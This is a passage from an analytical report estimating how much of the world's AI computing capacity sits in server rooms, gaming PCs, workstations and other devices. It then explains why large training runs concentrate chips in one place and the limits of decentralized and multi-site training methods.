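Another weakness is that Epoch AI divides Nvidia's chips among buyers by their share of its data-centre revenue, which includes network equipment. A hospital with one server needs far less of this equipment per chip than a company connecting thousands of servers. Chips and servers make up 80% to 85% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so a group of buyers that bought no network equipment would own 18% to 25% more chips than its share of revenue implies. That would raise the 8% ceiling to 9% or 10%.

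The count excludes cheaper GPUs that are common in small servers, such as gaming cards and Nvidia's L40. Omitting the L40 probably matters little. You et al. add L40 revenue to H100 revenue, and they cite an analyst who forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. At that year's H100 price of about $30,700, their method would have counted this revenue as 65,000 to 98,000 H100s, at most 0.5% of the world total. Gaming cards could matter more, since an office can put several in an ordinary server.

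### What spending and sales figures add

Market statistics provide a check that does not depend on Epoch AI's guess about neoclouds, but their figures for "on-premises" spending often include companies' own large data centres, so they overstate spending on server rooms. Pilz and Heim wrote in 2023 that roughly 60% of data centres belonged to the company whose hardware they housed.

According to IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758Bn USD Mark by 2029* (2025), cloud and shared environments accounted for 84.1% of the $82.0 billion spent worldwide on servers and storage for AI in the second quarter of 2025. The other 15.9%, about $13 billion, went to dedicated hardware, which serves a single organisation. In the following quarter, the cloud and shared portion rose to over 86%, according to IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025* (Fernandez,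 2026), which left less than $12 billion for dedicated hardware.

IDC also divided the spending in the second quarter of 2025 by type of buyer. Hyperscalers, cloud companies and digital service providers accounted for 86.7%, and all other buyers for 13.3%. Dedicated hardware made up 15.9% of the spending, so at least 2.6 percentage points of that, or about a sixth, must have come from the first group.

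If dedicated hardware averaged 14% to 16% of spending over 2025, it cost $45 billion to $51 billion, based on the $318 billion total in IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026). Its share of the world's computing capacity was probably smaller, because hyperscalers get a discount on Nvidia servers and their own chips can be far cheaper. You and colleagues cite an estimate that a Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000, or roughly $6,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with more than $20,000 for an H100. IDC's total also includes storage and servers without AI chips, so it covers a broader category than Epoch AI's count.

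Nvidia's own accounts are more recent but less specific. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia divided $89 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in July 2026 between hyperscale customers and a group called ACIE (AI clouds, industrial and enterprise). Fortune (2026) gives $40.3 billion for this second group, or 45% of the total, and says that it includes neoclouds, sovereign AI projects and on-premises enterprise customers. Nvidia does not say how much each contributes, so the figure is only a very loose upper limit on what ordinary companies buy.

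However, this group is growing quickly. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $75.2 billion in the previous quarter, and its hyperscale revenue has since grown by 13%. Revenue from all other data-centre customers must therefore have risen by about 25% in three months. Stolarski and colleagues also see demand spreading beyond the hyperscalers to neoclouds, government-backed programmes and companies starting to use AI agents. The ownership estimates for the end of 2025 may understate what ordinary companies own now, although neoclouds could account for most of the growth.

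Server makers' sales also give only a rough idea of how many AI servers are installed on-premises. Large cloud companies often order directly from the manufacturers that assemble servers, whereas a hospital or a bank usually buys from a brand such as Dell. Stolarski and colleagues estimate that Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise together earned about $46.7 billion from servers in the second quarter of 2026, or 28% of the market. That total includes servers without AI chips, and the same brands also supply neoclouds. Dell's server revenue grew by 165% in a year because of record orders for AI servers, but IDC does not say how many of them went to offices.

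| Evidence | Period | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation from Epoch AI's estimates | end of 2025 | AI computing capacity of owners other than those named and neoclouds | about 8% (4% to 12%) |
| IDC | second quarter of 2025 | AI hardware spending outside cloud and shared environments | 15.9% |
| IDC | second quarter of 2025 | AI hardware spending by buyers other than technology service companies | 13.3% |
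| Fernandez | third quarter of 2025 | AI hardware spending outside cloud and shared environments | under 14% |
| Stolarski and colleagues | second quarter of 2026 | revenue of four server brands, from servers of all kinds | 28% |
| Nvidia and Fortune | May to July 2026 | Nvidia's data-centre revenue from customers other than hyperscalers | 45% |

The figures in the first four rows are fairly close, given that Epoch AI starts from chip companies' revenue and IDC from sales of servers and storage. Both suggest that organisations outside the technology industry own roughly a tenth of the world's AI hardware. The last two rows are consistent with this but are weak evidence for it, because both include purchases by neoclouds.

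None of these sources counts the cheapest installations properly. If a small company buys an ordinary server and adds a GPU later, IDC classifies the machine as a server without an accelerator. Epoch AI would also miss the machine if the GPU were a gaming card.

### The move to complete racks

The design of new hardware limits how much of it can go into server rooms. The overwhelmingly popular form of Nvidia's Blackwell generation is a rack of 72 chips, according to You and colleagues. Even one GB200 rack exceeds the power limit of a server room, and the newer GB300 version needs about 163 kW, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the power per chip. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each of its GB300 racks. A hospital department can still buy a smaller Blackwell server, but such servers make up a minor part of Blackwell sales.

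IDC's figures suggest the same trend. Nvidia's rack systems use ARM processors, whereas the usual eight-GPU server has x86 processors from Intel or AMD. IDC estimates that ARM machines accounted for $53.0 billion, or about 60%, of spending on AI servers with accelerators in the first quarter of 2026. Spending on x86 machines was $34.6 billion, down by a third from two quarters earlier. The x86 figure includes purchases by hyperscalers, so it is not an estimate of what goes into offices. But if complete racks continue to take a larger part of the market, the share of new computing capacity that could fit into a server room will shrink.

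### Laboratories and university departments

Research institutions own very different amounts of hardware. El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory, contains about 44,500 of AMD's MI300A chips, equal to the number of GPUs in more than 5,500 eight-GPU servers. It is in a large data centre, and most university groups have nothing comparable.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their hardware. They typically had one to eight GPUs for days or weeks at a time. The paper also measured how long it would take to train various models on such hardware. For example, Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, was originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days. With more efficient settings, four GPUs could do the same in 18 days, which reduced the total from 192 GPU-days to 72.

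The survey is small and dates from before universities could buy Blackwell chips in any number. It also asked what researchers could use, not what their departments owned. Several people may share the same GPUs, and some of the machines may be in a central university data centre. Even so, the survey gives an idea of the scale. University departments are numerous, but their hardware adds little to the world's capacity. If 10,000 research groups each had a server with eight H100s, they would own 80,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of the total. With A100s, the previous generation, the share would be only about 0.13%.

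### A range for the server-room share

No published survey counts the AI chips in server rooms. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report on the energy use of US data centres does divide servers by type of space, but it covers one country, and companies bought most of the world's AI chips after 2023, the last year for which it estimates actual consumption. The share of server rooms therefore has to come from a calculation with two factors:

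server-room share = share of owners other than those named and neoclouds × fraction of their hardware in rooms below 0.1 MW

The ownership calculation gives 4% to 12% for the first factor, with a central value of 8%. The second factor is harder to estimate, but the fraction should be below one half because these owners probably keep most of their hardware in commercial-scale data centres. A plausible range is 10% to 40%, with a central value of 25%, though this is a judgement that no measurements support.

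| | Share of these owners | Fraction in server rooms | Server-room share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 10% | 0.4% | 80,000 |
| Central | 8% | 25% | 2% | 400,000 |
| High | 12% | 40% | 4.8% | 960,000 |

Server rooms thus probably held between 0.4% and 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, not counting gaming cards. The central estimate is equivalent to 25,000 rooms with 16 H100s each, and the high estimate to 60,000 such rooms. The world has enough hospitals, universities and medium-sized companies that either number seems possible, so this comparison does not narrow the range.

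The range is inferred entirely from indirect data. The neocloud share and the fraction in small rooms are guesses, and together they account for nearly all of the twelvefold difference between the low and high estimates. A survey of randomly chosen organisations, recording how many AI chips each has and how much power its server room can supply, would improve the estimate more than better data on chip sales.

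## Personal computers and workstations

The gaming GPUs that Epoch AI's count leaves out are in hundreds of millions of PCs, so together they could provide a lot of computing capacity. For example, 150 million cards, each with 5% of an H100's speed, would equal 7.5 million H100s. That is nearly a fifth of the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had probably sold by the end of September 2026.

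A better estimate replaces these round numbers with evidence for each class of device:

total H100-equivalents = sum over all classes of (number in use × peak speed of one device ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Unless stated otherwise, the speeds below are for 16-bit arithmetic, which gives most chips about the same rating as Epoch AI's 8-bit comparison.

### How many gaming GPUs are in use

Desktop PCs usually have their gaming GPU on a separate graphics card. Jon Peddie Research, a market research company, estimates every quarter how many of these cards manufacturers ship. The latest edition, Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, gives 11.2 million for the third quarter of 2026. Earlier editions, some of them republished by TechPowerUp (2024) and by I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025), fill in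 the other quarters:

| Year | Cards shipped per quarter (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.7, 9.5, 8.1, about 8.3 | about 34.6 |
| 2025 | 9.2, about 11.7, 12.0, 11.5 | about 44.4 |
| 2026, first three quarters | 11.8, 12.5, 11.2 | 35.5 |

Manufacturers therefore shipped about 115 million cards in eleven quarters, or 42 million a year. Earlier sales were sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Shipments reached 12.7 million in the third quarter of 2021 (TechPowerUp, 2021), but in the second quarter of 2023 they were 36% lower than a year before (TechPowerUp, 2023). An average of 42 million a year is a reasonable guess for the last six years.

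The number of cards still in use depends on how long they last, and there is little data on this. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), an earlier estimate of the world total, assumed an average of six years, based mostly on anecdotal reports. Its low case used three years, which is typical of heavily used data-centre GPUs. Jon Peddie Research's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) forecasts that 193 million cards will be in use at the end of 2030. This equals between four and five years of shipments, which falls between AI Impacts' two figures.

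Such forecasts change a lot. In December 2025 the same company expected 152 million cards to be in use by 2029, according to GraphicSpeak's *JPR* (2025). Two quarters later, the company had raised its 2029 forecast to 183 million (Peddie, 2026, *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*).

Laptops also contain gaming GPUs, and the company's other figures allow a rough estimate of how many. It counted 72.8 million PC GPUs of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, according to *JPR 数据：全球 PC GPU 出货量 2026Q3 环比下降 3.6%、同比下降 5.0%* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Of these, 54.9 million were integrated GPUs, which are part of the PC's main processor and much slower, according to IT之家's *JPR 数据：全球 PC 客户端 CPU 出货量 2026Q3 同比 -6.5%、环比 -3.4%* (2026). The other 17.9 million were separate ("discrete") GPUs. Subtracting the 11.2 million desktop cards leaves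 6.7 million in laptops, or about 27 million a year. The annual figure extrapolates from a single weak quarter, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

| | Three-year life | Four and a half years | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop cards (42 million a year) | 125 million | 190 million | 250 million |
| Laptop GPUs (27 million a year) | 80 million | 120 million | 160 million |
| Total | 205 million | 310 million | 410 million |

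### How fast they are

Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, surveys its users' hardware every month. The Geek's *GeForce RTX 5070 стала самой популярной видеокартой Steam*, a Russian article on the November 2026 survey, lists the shares of eight common Nvidia GPUs. The speeds in the table are based on Nvidia's specifications.

| GPU | Share of surveyed PCs | Memory | 16-bit peak (teraFLOP/s) | Compared with an H100 |
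|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 3.91% | 12 GB | 62 | 6.2% |
| RTX 3060 | 3.74% | 12 GB | 25 | 2.6% |
| RTX 4060 (laptop) | 3.61% | 8 GB | up to 29 | 2.9% |
| RTX 4060 | 3.44% | 8 GB | 30 | 3.1% |
| RTX 3050 | 3.26% | 6 or 8 GB | 18 | 1.8% |
| RTX 5060 | 3.20% | 8 GB | 38 | 3.9% |
| GTX 1650 | 2.41% | 4 GB | 6 | 0.6% |
| RTX 5080 | 1.84% | 16 GB | 113 | 11.4% |

Weighted by their shares, these GPUs average 3.8% of an H100, but they account for only a quarter of the surveyed PCs. The fastest cards, such as the RTX 4090 and 5090, are missing and would raise the average. Steam surveys only people who play games, and many office PCs have slower cards. A range of 2.5% to 5% allows for both.

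The survey's results also fluctuate because participation is voluntary. The RTX 5070's share fell from 6.15% in September to 3.78% in October (Gerke, 2026, *RTX 3060 erobert sich den ersten Platz von der RTX 5070 zurück*). The proportion of users with Steam set to simplified Chinese dropped by nine percentage points in the same month, so the RTX 5070's share probably fell because different users took part. With the RTX 5070 at its September share, the average would rise only from 3.8% to 4.0%.

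The choice of specification matters more. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 with 3,352 trillion operations per second, 16 times the 209.5 teraFLOP/s that Codesota lists. The advertised figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. The table's figures are for 16-bit multiplication with the running total kept in 32 bits, which Nvidia's gaming GPUs do at half speed. A 16-bit total is often enough for inference, and using one would double the figure for every RTX card. An 8-bit comparison would lower the average by roughly a tenth, since the RTX 3060 and other cards of its generation cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

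Multiplying the number of GPUs by the average speed gives the total:

| | GPUs in use | Average speed | H100-equivalents | Compared with 40 million in AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 205 million | 2.5% | 5 million | 13% |
| Central | 310 million | 3.8% | 12 million | 30% |
| High | 410 million | 5% | 20.5 million | 51% |

The central estimate is more than twice Google's capacity at the end of 2025. Gaming GPUs also have far more raw capacity than server rooms, which have less than 1 million H100-equivalents even in the high estimate for the same date.

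### The shift towards AI chips since 2023

A few years ago, PCs probably held most of the world's GPU capacity. AI Impacts estimated that all GPUs and TPUs together could perform about 3.98 × 10²¹ operations per second in early 2023, with a range of 1.41 to 7.77 × 10²¹. It multiplied each year's spending on GPUs by the operations per second that a dollar bought, then subtracted the capacity of GPUs that had probably stopped working. Google's TPUs contributed less than 1% of the total.

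AI Impacts added a note in December 2024 saying that its analysis had not distinguished typical from maximum performance and that its figures probably describe the maximum. H100-equivalents also describe maximum performance, so the two can still be compared after adjusting for precision. AI Impacts measured GPU performance in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing its total by the H100's 16-bit speed gives 4 million H100s. Recent gaming GPUs are about twice as fast in 16-bit as in 32-bit arithmetic, which would raise the result to 8 million at most.

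AI chips made up a small part of that. Epoch AI's world total was 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. If it also tripled in each of the two years before that, it was about 700,000 at the end of 2022. Most of the remainder was in PCs, including integrated GPUs, which AI Impacts seems to have counted. By late 2026, gaming GPUs provided only about 23% of the combined capacity of gaming GPUs and AI chips (11% to 34% in the low and high cases).

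The shift in computing power from gaming GPUs to AI chips is continuing. If new gaming GPUs average 5% of an H100's performance, which is between that of the RTX 5060 and the RTX 5070, the 17.9 million shipped in the third quarter of 2026 added about 900,000 H100-equivalents. AI chips probably added about 8 million in the same quarter.

Competition for memory chips is one reason PCs are falling behind. Engadget's *Why is the NVIDIA RTX 3060 still the most popular GPU* (2026) reports that demand from AI data centres caused a shortage of them. The median price of an RTX 5070 at the retailer Newegg rose from $660 in June to $900 in August, compared with Nvidia's list price of $549. Nvidia reportedly resumed production of the RTX 3060, a 2021 card that uses an older type of memory.

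Sales held up at first, with shipments of desktop cards reaching 12.5 million in the second quarter. Peddie suspects that people were buying before prices rose further. Sales fell by 9.9% in the third quarter, when they normally increase. Peddie attributes the fall to the cost of memory and other components, and to customers having bought early. Shipments of discrete GPUs, including those in laptops, were 11% lower than a year earlier.

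Manufacturers shipped 35.5 million desktop graphics cards in the first three quarters of 2026, 8% more than in the same period of 2025, although Jon Peddie Research had predicted a fall of almost 10% for the year. The company now expects annual shipments to drop to 33.6 million by 2028, a quarter below the 2025 level. Lower sales do not immediately reduce the capacity in use, because owners who cannot afford a new card keep the old one. The RTX 3060 shared first place among graphics cards in Steam's October survey, more than five years after its release.

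### Workstations, desktop AI machines, laptops and phones

Professional workstations can contain much faster GPUs than gaming PCs. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of memory and does about 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half as many as an H100. Most workstations have cheaper cards, but a million machines with this card would amount to 500,000 H100-equivalents. The shipment figures above already include workstation cards, so if many of them are this fast, it would mainly mean that the assumed average speed is too low.

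In October 2025 Nvidia began selling the DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI developers. It cost $3,999 at launch and has 128 GB of memory, four times as much as an RTX 5090. Nvidia advertises 1,000 trillion operations per second, again in 4-bit arithmetic with half of the numbers skipped. In 16-bit arithmetic it is 6% to 13% as fast as an H100, depending on the precision of the running totals, so a million of these machines would add 60,000 to 130,000 H100-equivalents. The larger DGX Station is also a workstation by location, but it contains one of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, which is an AI chip by any sensible definition. It is more than twice as fast as an H100.

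Like the DGX Spark, Apple's Macs have one large memory shared by the processor and the GPU. Apple offered the 2025 Mac Studio with up to 512 GB, more than six times the 80 GB of an H100. The Mac Studio's peak speed is only a few per cent of an H100's, so H100-equivalents give a poor idea of what it is useful for. In 2018, Apple stopped publishing the number of Macs it sells. Macs of all kinds made up 2.25% of computers in the Steam survey in November 2026, but people who buy a Mac for AI work are unlikely to be typical Steam users.

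Ordinary laptops are far more numerous. In *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, Peddie (2026) expects 3 billion PC GPUs to be in use by 2029, most of them integrated. If a billion integrated GPUs each delivered 2 teraFLOP/s, or 0.2% of an H100's performance, they would add 2 million H100-equivalents.

Many new laptops also have a neural processing unit (NPU), a small part of the processor designed for AI. Microsoft requires laptops branded as Copilot+ PCs to have an NPU that can perform at least 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 2% of an H100's 8-bit speed. Manufacturers shipped 60.8 million PC processors in the third quarter of 2026. If every one had an NPU that just met Microsoft's requirement, they would have added 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The real number must be lower unless faster NPUs make up for the many processors that have none.

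Phones have comparable units. Apple rated the one in its iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion operations per second, so 100 million such phones would equal about 1.8 million H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. The total for all phones could therefore be as large as that for gaming GPUs, but it would mean very little, because a phone has only a few gigabytes of memory to spare, runs on a battery and slows down when it gets hot. For this reason, the estimate of 5 to 20.5 million covers only discrete GPUs.

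### Gaming GPUs outside PCs

Some of the cards in the estimate are not in personal computers. According to TechPowerUp's copy of the 2021 shipment report, graphics cards also go into servers, scientific instruments, and "farms" that render films or mine cryptocurrency. Jon Peddie Research's figures would include a data centre full of gaming cards, but Epoch AI's would not.

One reason to use gaming cards for AI is their price. At its list price, an RTX 5070 costs about $8,900 per H100-equivalent, compared with $14,700 for a GB200 at about $37,200, the midpoint of Epoch AI's price range. Neither figure includes the rest of the computer. The memory shortage has removed almost all of this advantage, because at the August price of $900 the RTX 5070 costs $14,500 per H100-equivalent. Export controls are another reason. After the United States restricted sales of the RTX 4090 to China in October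 2023, workshops there reportedly took the chips off gaming cards and mounted them on boards for AI servers.

Nvidia discourages the use of its gaming cards in data centres. Since late 2017, the licence for the cards' driver software has prohibited its use there, except for blockchain processing. Nvidia said at the time that it did not mean to stop researchers who use a few cards. The restriction applies to the software, but buyers can hardly use Nvidia's own AI tools without it. The licence is a private contract, so Nvidia has to discover violations itself, and a shop that sells a thousand cards may not know where they will be installed.

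Online marketplaces make the boundary even less clear, because a customer may be renting a computer in someone's home. On Vast.ai, individuals and small data centres rent out GPUs, including gaming cards, by the hour. Salad pays people for the use of their gaming PCs.

### What the capacity is used for

Gaming GPUs spend most of their working time on games. Millions of gamers use AI every evening, if AI is defined broadly enough to include Nvidia's DLSS software, which uses a neural network to enlarge images so that games run faster.

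The amount of capacity used for running language models or image generators is much smaller, and no survey measures it. If 5% of owners did this for one hour a day, they would use on average:

12 million × 5% × 1/24 = 25,000 H100-equivalents

That is about 0.06% of the capacity in AI chips. Both inputs are guesses, but even if the true share were ten times as large, AI on gaming PCs would use less capacity than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

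### How much one actor could assemble

A regulator may care more about how much of this capacity a single company, government or group could bring together. Several factors make that amount smaller than the raw total.

**Memory.** A GPU works efficiently only on a model that fits in its memory. Steam's data on the memory of users' GPUs are hard to trust. According to IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), the share with 16 GB fell by more than nine percentage points in November alone, to 17.07%. In August, HotHardware suspected that the 16 GB category included many integrated GPUs, which borrow the computer's main memory. The table of eight GPUs is a better guide. Those with at least 12 GB make up 37% of the eight by number but 57% by capacity, because faster cards tend to have more memory. Requiring 16 GB would leave 22% of the capacity usable, and requiring 8 GB would leave at least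 92%.

**Hours switched on.** A plausible central value is six hours a day, or 25% of the time, with a range of two to twelve hours. The six-hour figure is an assumption and would be too low for people who were paid to leave their PCs running.

**Willingness.** Two precedents suggest roughly how many owners would take part. In early 2020 more than a million people were lending their computers to Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins for medical research. One million is about 0.3% of 310 million GPUs. Cryptocurrency mining attracted more because it paid. At its peak in 2022 the Ethereum network performed about 1,000 trillion hashes (its unit of work) per second. An RTX 3060 can do about 50 million, so the network was equivalent to about 20 million of these cards, or 6% of 310 million. Some of that capacity was in specialised machines and commercial mining farms, so 6% is a generous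 upper estimate. The central case assumes that 1% take part.

**Software support.** Programmers write most AI software for Nvidia's GPUs first. Nvidia made 72% of the GPUs in the November Steam survey, but many of the rest were integrated. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* puts Nvidia's share of new desktop cards at 90%.

**Home connections.** Some PCs have slow or unreliable internet access, but most connections are good enough if each PC works on a separate task and returns only a short result. The central case therefore keeps 80% of the capacity and the low case 50%.

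The table shows the proportion that each factor leaves and the remaining H100-equivalents:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw capacity | 5.1 million | 12 million | 20.5 million |
| Enough memory | 22%: 1.1 million | 57%: 6.8 million | 92%: 19 million |
| Switched on | 8%: 94,000 | 25%: 1.7 million | 50%: 9.4 million |
| Owner willing | 0.3%: 280 | 1%: 17,000 | 6%: 570,000 |
| Software support | 72%: 200 | 90%: 15,000 | 100%: 570,000 |
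| Adequate connection | 50%: 100 | 80%: 12,000 | 100%: 570,000 |

The central result is about a thousandth of the raw capacity, or roughly what one typical new data centre of 2023 could hold. The high result is close to the 615,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. The low and high results are both unlikely, because every factor would have to be unfavourable or favourable at once. Of these factors, owners' willingness affects the result most and has the weakest evidence. An actor who took over PCs with malware would not need the owners' consent, but many owners would notice the noise, heat and slower games.

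An organisation could avoid most of these problems by buying the cards. To own 12,000 H100-equivalents, it would need about 57,000 RTX 5090s, and the cards alone would draw 33 MW. It would then be running a data centre, whose power supply and cooling an inspector could look for.

The reduction for home connections applies only to work that the organiser can divide into independent tasks, such as answering separate questions with a small model. When many GPUs train a single model, they must exchange large amounts of data throughout the run, and a home connection is thousands of times slower than the links inside an AI server. The usable share of the 12,000 could therefore be far below 80% for this kind of training.

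## Why large training runs use chips in one place

A language model learns in small steps, often more than 100,000 in one training run. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, predict each next token (a word or part of a word) and measure how wrong the predictions were. They then calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The chips adjust all the parameters slightly, and the next step starts from the new values.

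Engineers usually combine several ways of dividing a training step among chips. In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups compute different gradients and have to average them before changing any parameters, to keep their copies identical. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds only some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the group with the next layers. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculations within one layer, which requires the most communication of the three.

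Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) write in *Agora* that Meta, for example, combined four such methods to train Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. Engineers keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where links carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, and use the other methods across the slower links between servers. The chips exchange results several times per second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

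### How many chips a run needs

The duration of a run depends on four quantities:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved)

The last factor is well below one, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes 30%. The article also implies that Grok 4, the largest training run known in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. To finish such a run in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chips must together sustain:

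5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

An H100 running at 30% of its 16-bit peak sustains about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the run needs about 195,000 of them. A gaming card that sustains 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 29% of the RTX 5090's peak, is a fifth as fast. The run would need about 965,000 such cards, and the cards alone would draw 555 MW.

With gaming GPUs of average speed (3.8% of an H100), the number rises to about 5.4 million. If their owners switch them on for six hours a day, it rises to more than 21 million, or 7% of the estimated 310 million in use. By comparison, Ethereum mining used 6% at most.

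These numbers are based on the assumption that communication takes no time and that every GPU has enough memory. During training, a GPU has to store the gradient and several running averages as well as the parameters. In a common set-up this takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. Storing this takes 14 H100s or 35 RTX 5090s, and the intermediate results need further space. On its own, an RTX 5090 with 32 GB could train a model of at most 2 billion parameters with this set-up.

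### How long the exchange takes

One copy of the updates for a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB in 16-bit numbers. The table shows how long it would take to move this copy over three kinds of link, once and 100,000 times.

| Link | Speed | One transfer | 100,000 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between GPUs in a server | 900 GB/s | 0.16 seconds | 4.3 hours |
| Between servers in a data centre | 400 Gbit/s | 2.8 seconds | 3.2 days |
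| Home upload | 100 Mbit/s | 3.1 hours | 35 years |

The real difference is even larger. A server with eight H100s normally has eight of the 400 Gbit/s links and can send a different part of the update over each. Data centres also avoid much of the delay by sending one part of the update while the chips calculate the next. This hardly helps at home when the transfer takes hours and the calculation takes seconds. Adding more PCs doesn't help either, since each still has to send and receive a full-sized update. A common method of averaging gradients moves about twice the size of the update over each participant's connection, so even the 35-year estimate is too low.

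Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) makes a similar calculation for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. With 32-bit numbers and an upload speed of 60 Mbit/s, which Epoch AI considers typical for a home, each of about 235,000 updates would take eight days, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

Ordinary training also depends on every chip finishing its part of each step. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most caused by faulty GPUs or memory. Meta could replace a broken chip with an identical one and resume from a saved copy. Home PCs would drop out far more often. If each of 965,000 owners switched off their PC once a day, one would leave every 0.09 seconds on average, and the run would never complete a step.

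### Methods that need less communication

The best-known remedy is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each participant has a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps, perhaps 100 or 500. Only then do the participants compare results. Each one subtracts its new parameters from the shared parameters it started with, and the organiser averages these differences:

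average difference = (1 ÷ M) × sum over M participants of (shared parameters at the start − participant's parameters after H steps)

The organiser treats this average like a gradient and uses it to make one large update to the shared model. Everyone starts the next round from the updated model. With 500 steps between exchanges, 100,000 steps require 200 exchanges. Sending 140 GB 200 times over a 100 Mbit/s upload takes 26 days, compared with 35 years if it is sent after every step.

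DiLoCo uses computation less efficiently than an ordinary run because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect on the model as reducing the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need six times the computation of an ordinary run. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and nobody has tested DiLoCo with anywhere near that many participants. Each participant must also have enough memory for the whole model, so the method suits servers much better than PCs.

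Another approach is to compress the updates. Participants can send each number with fewer bits or send only the largest changes. They usually keep a record of what they left out and add it to a later update, so that small but persistent changes eventually get through. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined these ideas with local training. From every 4,096 numbers, each participant sent the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

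64 × (2 + 12) bits ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

Compression reduced each update for a 72-billion-parameter model to about 2 GB, 146 times smaller than at the usual 32 bits per parameter. In the reported run, an exchange among 20 participants took 70 seconds on average, after 20 minutes of calculation, and no participant used more than 110 Mbit/s for uploads or 500 Mbit/s for downloads. These figures seem inconsistent, because downloading 2 GB from each of 19 others at 500 Mbit/s takes about 10 minutes. The reported time would make sense if the limits applied separately to each of a participant's eight GPUs, in which case an ordinary home connection would be much slower.

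Participants can also keep training while they exchange updates, so they spend less time waiting. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, does this by dividing the parameters into parts and exchanging one part at a time. Together with 4-bit updates, this reduces the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100, according to Epoch AI.

None of these methods makes the model fit in a gaming card's memory. For that, the organiser has to split the model so that each machine stores only a few layers. The machines must then send each other intermediate results for every piece of text. In the 8.6-billion-parameter model that Avraham and colleagues trained, the results for each piece take up 4,096 tokens × 5,120 numbers × 32 bits, or about 670 million bits. Sending them takes 3.4 seconds at 200 Mbit/s, the minimum speed for participants. The researchers changed the model's design so that machines could send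 a hundredth as much and reconstruct the rest, which cuts the time to 0.03 seconds.

Several machines hold the same layers, and their copies must stay similar. Avraham and colleagues had the machines average a different 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. This exchange also took place while training continued. Splitting a model by layers becomes easier as models grow, because doubling a model's width roughly doubles the intermediate results but quadruples the calculation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

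### Training across several data centres

*Distributed training* can mean one company linking several of its own data centres or volunteers pooling their hardware over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), an analysis of the consequences for AI governance, treats these as separate developments. Linking data centres involves a few well-known companies that own large buildings.

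The main motive for splitting a training run across several sites is electricity. Epoch AI reports that in the United States, requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities are also reluctant to build power lines for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. Using several smaller sites near existing power plants could avoid some of these problems.

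To test whether this would work, Epoch AI planned a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The run would use about 3.7 million GPUs for 100 days and perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 100 times as many as Grok 4 required. It would need about 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI wanted the exchange to take at most 5% of that time, or about a quarter of a second.

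Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 km of optical fibre between the sites. The model in this plan has 72 trillion parameters, so a 16-bit update contains about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. A connection of 6 petabits per second would transmit it in about 0.19 seconds, which just meets the target. The connection would have 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost only $410 million. The GPU racks would cost about $150 billion.

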